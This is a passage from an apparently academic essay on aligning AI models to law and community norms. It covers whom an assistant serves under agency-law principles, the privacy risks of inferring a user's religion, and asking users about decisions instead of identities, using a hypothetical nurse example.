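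The established principles that Kolt and colleagues refer to also make membership relevant, because they often depend on domicile or nationality, as the cases on wills and divorce show. Location data cannot establish either one. Location is the easiest factor to detect, but it hides overlapping memberships, since a person can have two nationalities but be in only one place.

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law applies. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) discusses a related question he calls orientation, which is whom an AI system should look to for its goals and values. He would draw the answer from existing law on relationships such as the one between an agent and a principal, the person the agent acts for. An assistant booking a hotel should serve the traveller, even if its developer would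 earn more commission from a different room. It still owes something to society if its conduct could harm others, and it may not blackmail the hotelier.

Under this approach, the nurse's assistant works for her, within limits that protect the patient. This is similar to letting the person choose except where other people's protections are at stake. It determines whom the assistant serves, but not which of her communities' norms she would want it to follow.

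In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, Boeglin argued that following local law would naturally reflect the different values of different societies. He also thought a developer might reasonably decline to align its systems with the laws of a jurisdiction whose values it rejects. A court that refuses to apply a foreign rule on public policy grounds rejects one rule in one case and gives the parties its reasons, but a developer could reject a country's laws in advance for everyone. Developers would then regain the private power that legal alignment was meant to reduce, where values differ most.

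Following the law also does little for communities that are not states, because their rules would count only where a country's law gives them effect. The nurse's duty of confidentiality would count, since most legal systems protect it, but her wish for the family to hear before anyone else would count only if she told the AI system about it.

### Guessing a religion or asking about it

A system that applies a religious or national norm because of who the user is must rely on an assumption about her religion or nationality. Earlier research cited by Yan and colleagues shows that models can infer personal attributes from ordinary text. Users can't see, contest or opt out of such inferences. European data protection law treats religious belief and ethnic origin as especially sensitive, and generally forbids companies to process data about them without a specific justification such as explicit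 consent.

When an AI system guesses which communities a user belongs to, a correct guess can do as much harm as a mistaken one. Someone who has quietly left a religion may be in danger if a shared device or a carelessly worded message reveals it, particularly where the authorities question converts, as they do in Egypt. If the guess is wrong, the user gets advice based on the norms of a community they don't belong to, and may never learn why the advice was odd.

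An AI system can avoid much of this by asking the user. She knows which communities she belongs to and, usually, which of them matters to her on the question. She can also correct a misunderstanding before it affects anyone. The evidence on combined identities also supports asking, because a system that tends to drop one identity cannot be relied on to detect a conflict between two.

There are also good arguments against asking users about their memberships. Boeglin considers it sensible for now that ChatGPT's agent asks for permission before consequential actions, but he thinks that asking won't always be possible and that an assistant that keeps asking won't be very useful. Asking about religion also collects the same sensitive information as inferring it would, and some users will feel obliged to answer. Users may also gain something by answering falsely, as with unverified claims to a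 profession.

The assistant can reduce most of these difficulties by asking about the decision instead of the membership. It doesn't need to know the nurse's religion and could instead ask whether, if the patient agrees, she would like his family to hear the news before anyone else. Her answer gives the assistant what it needs for the draft and reveals much less about her. The question also works for a nurse who follows the custom without sharing the faith, or who dislikes the custom despite being a believer.

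The assistant can further limit its questions by asking only when the answer would change what it does. All four views lead to a private reply that waits for the patient's consent, so the assistant can draft that part without asking the user anything. Her answer matters only for what she adds about the family. If each question takes her ten seconds and saves her from correcting one draft in five, asking is worthwhile when a correction takes more than 50 seconds.

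The nurse cannot answer for the patient or his brother, who are not in the conversation, so they depend on protections that the assistant applies without being asked. OpenAI's Spec includes one called contextual integrity, the idea that information suited to one setting may not belong in another. KIberblick reports the Spec's example of a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant and later asks for help with a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. Similarly, if the nurse mentioned her faith to the assistant months ago, it may consider this when offering her a choice about the family, but the message to the brother should not reveal her religion or anything about the patient's condition.
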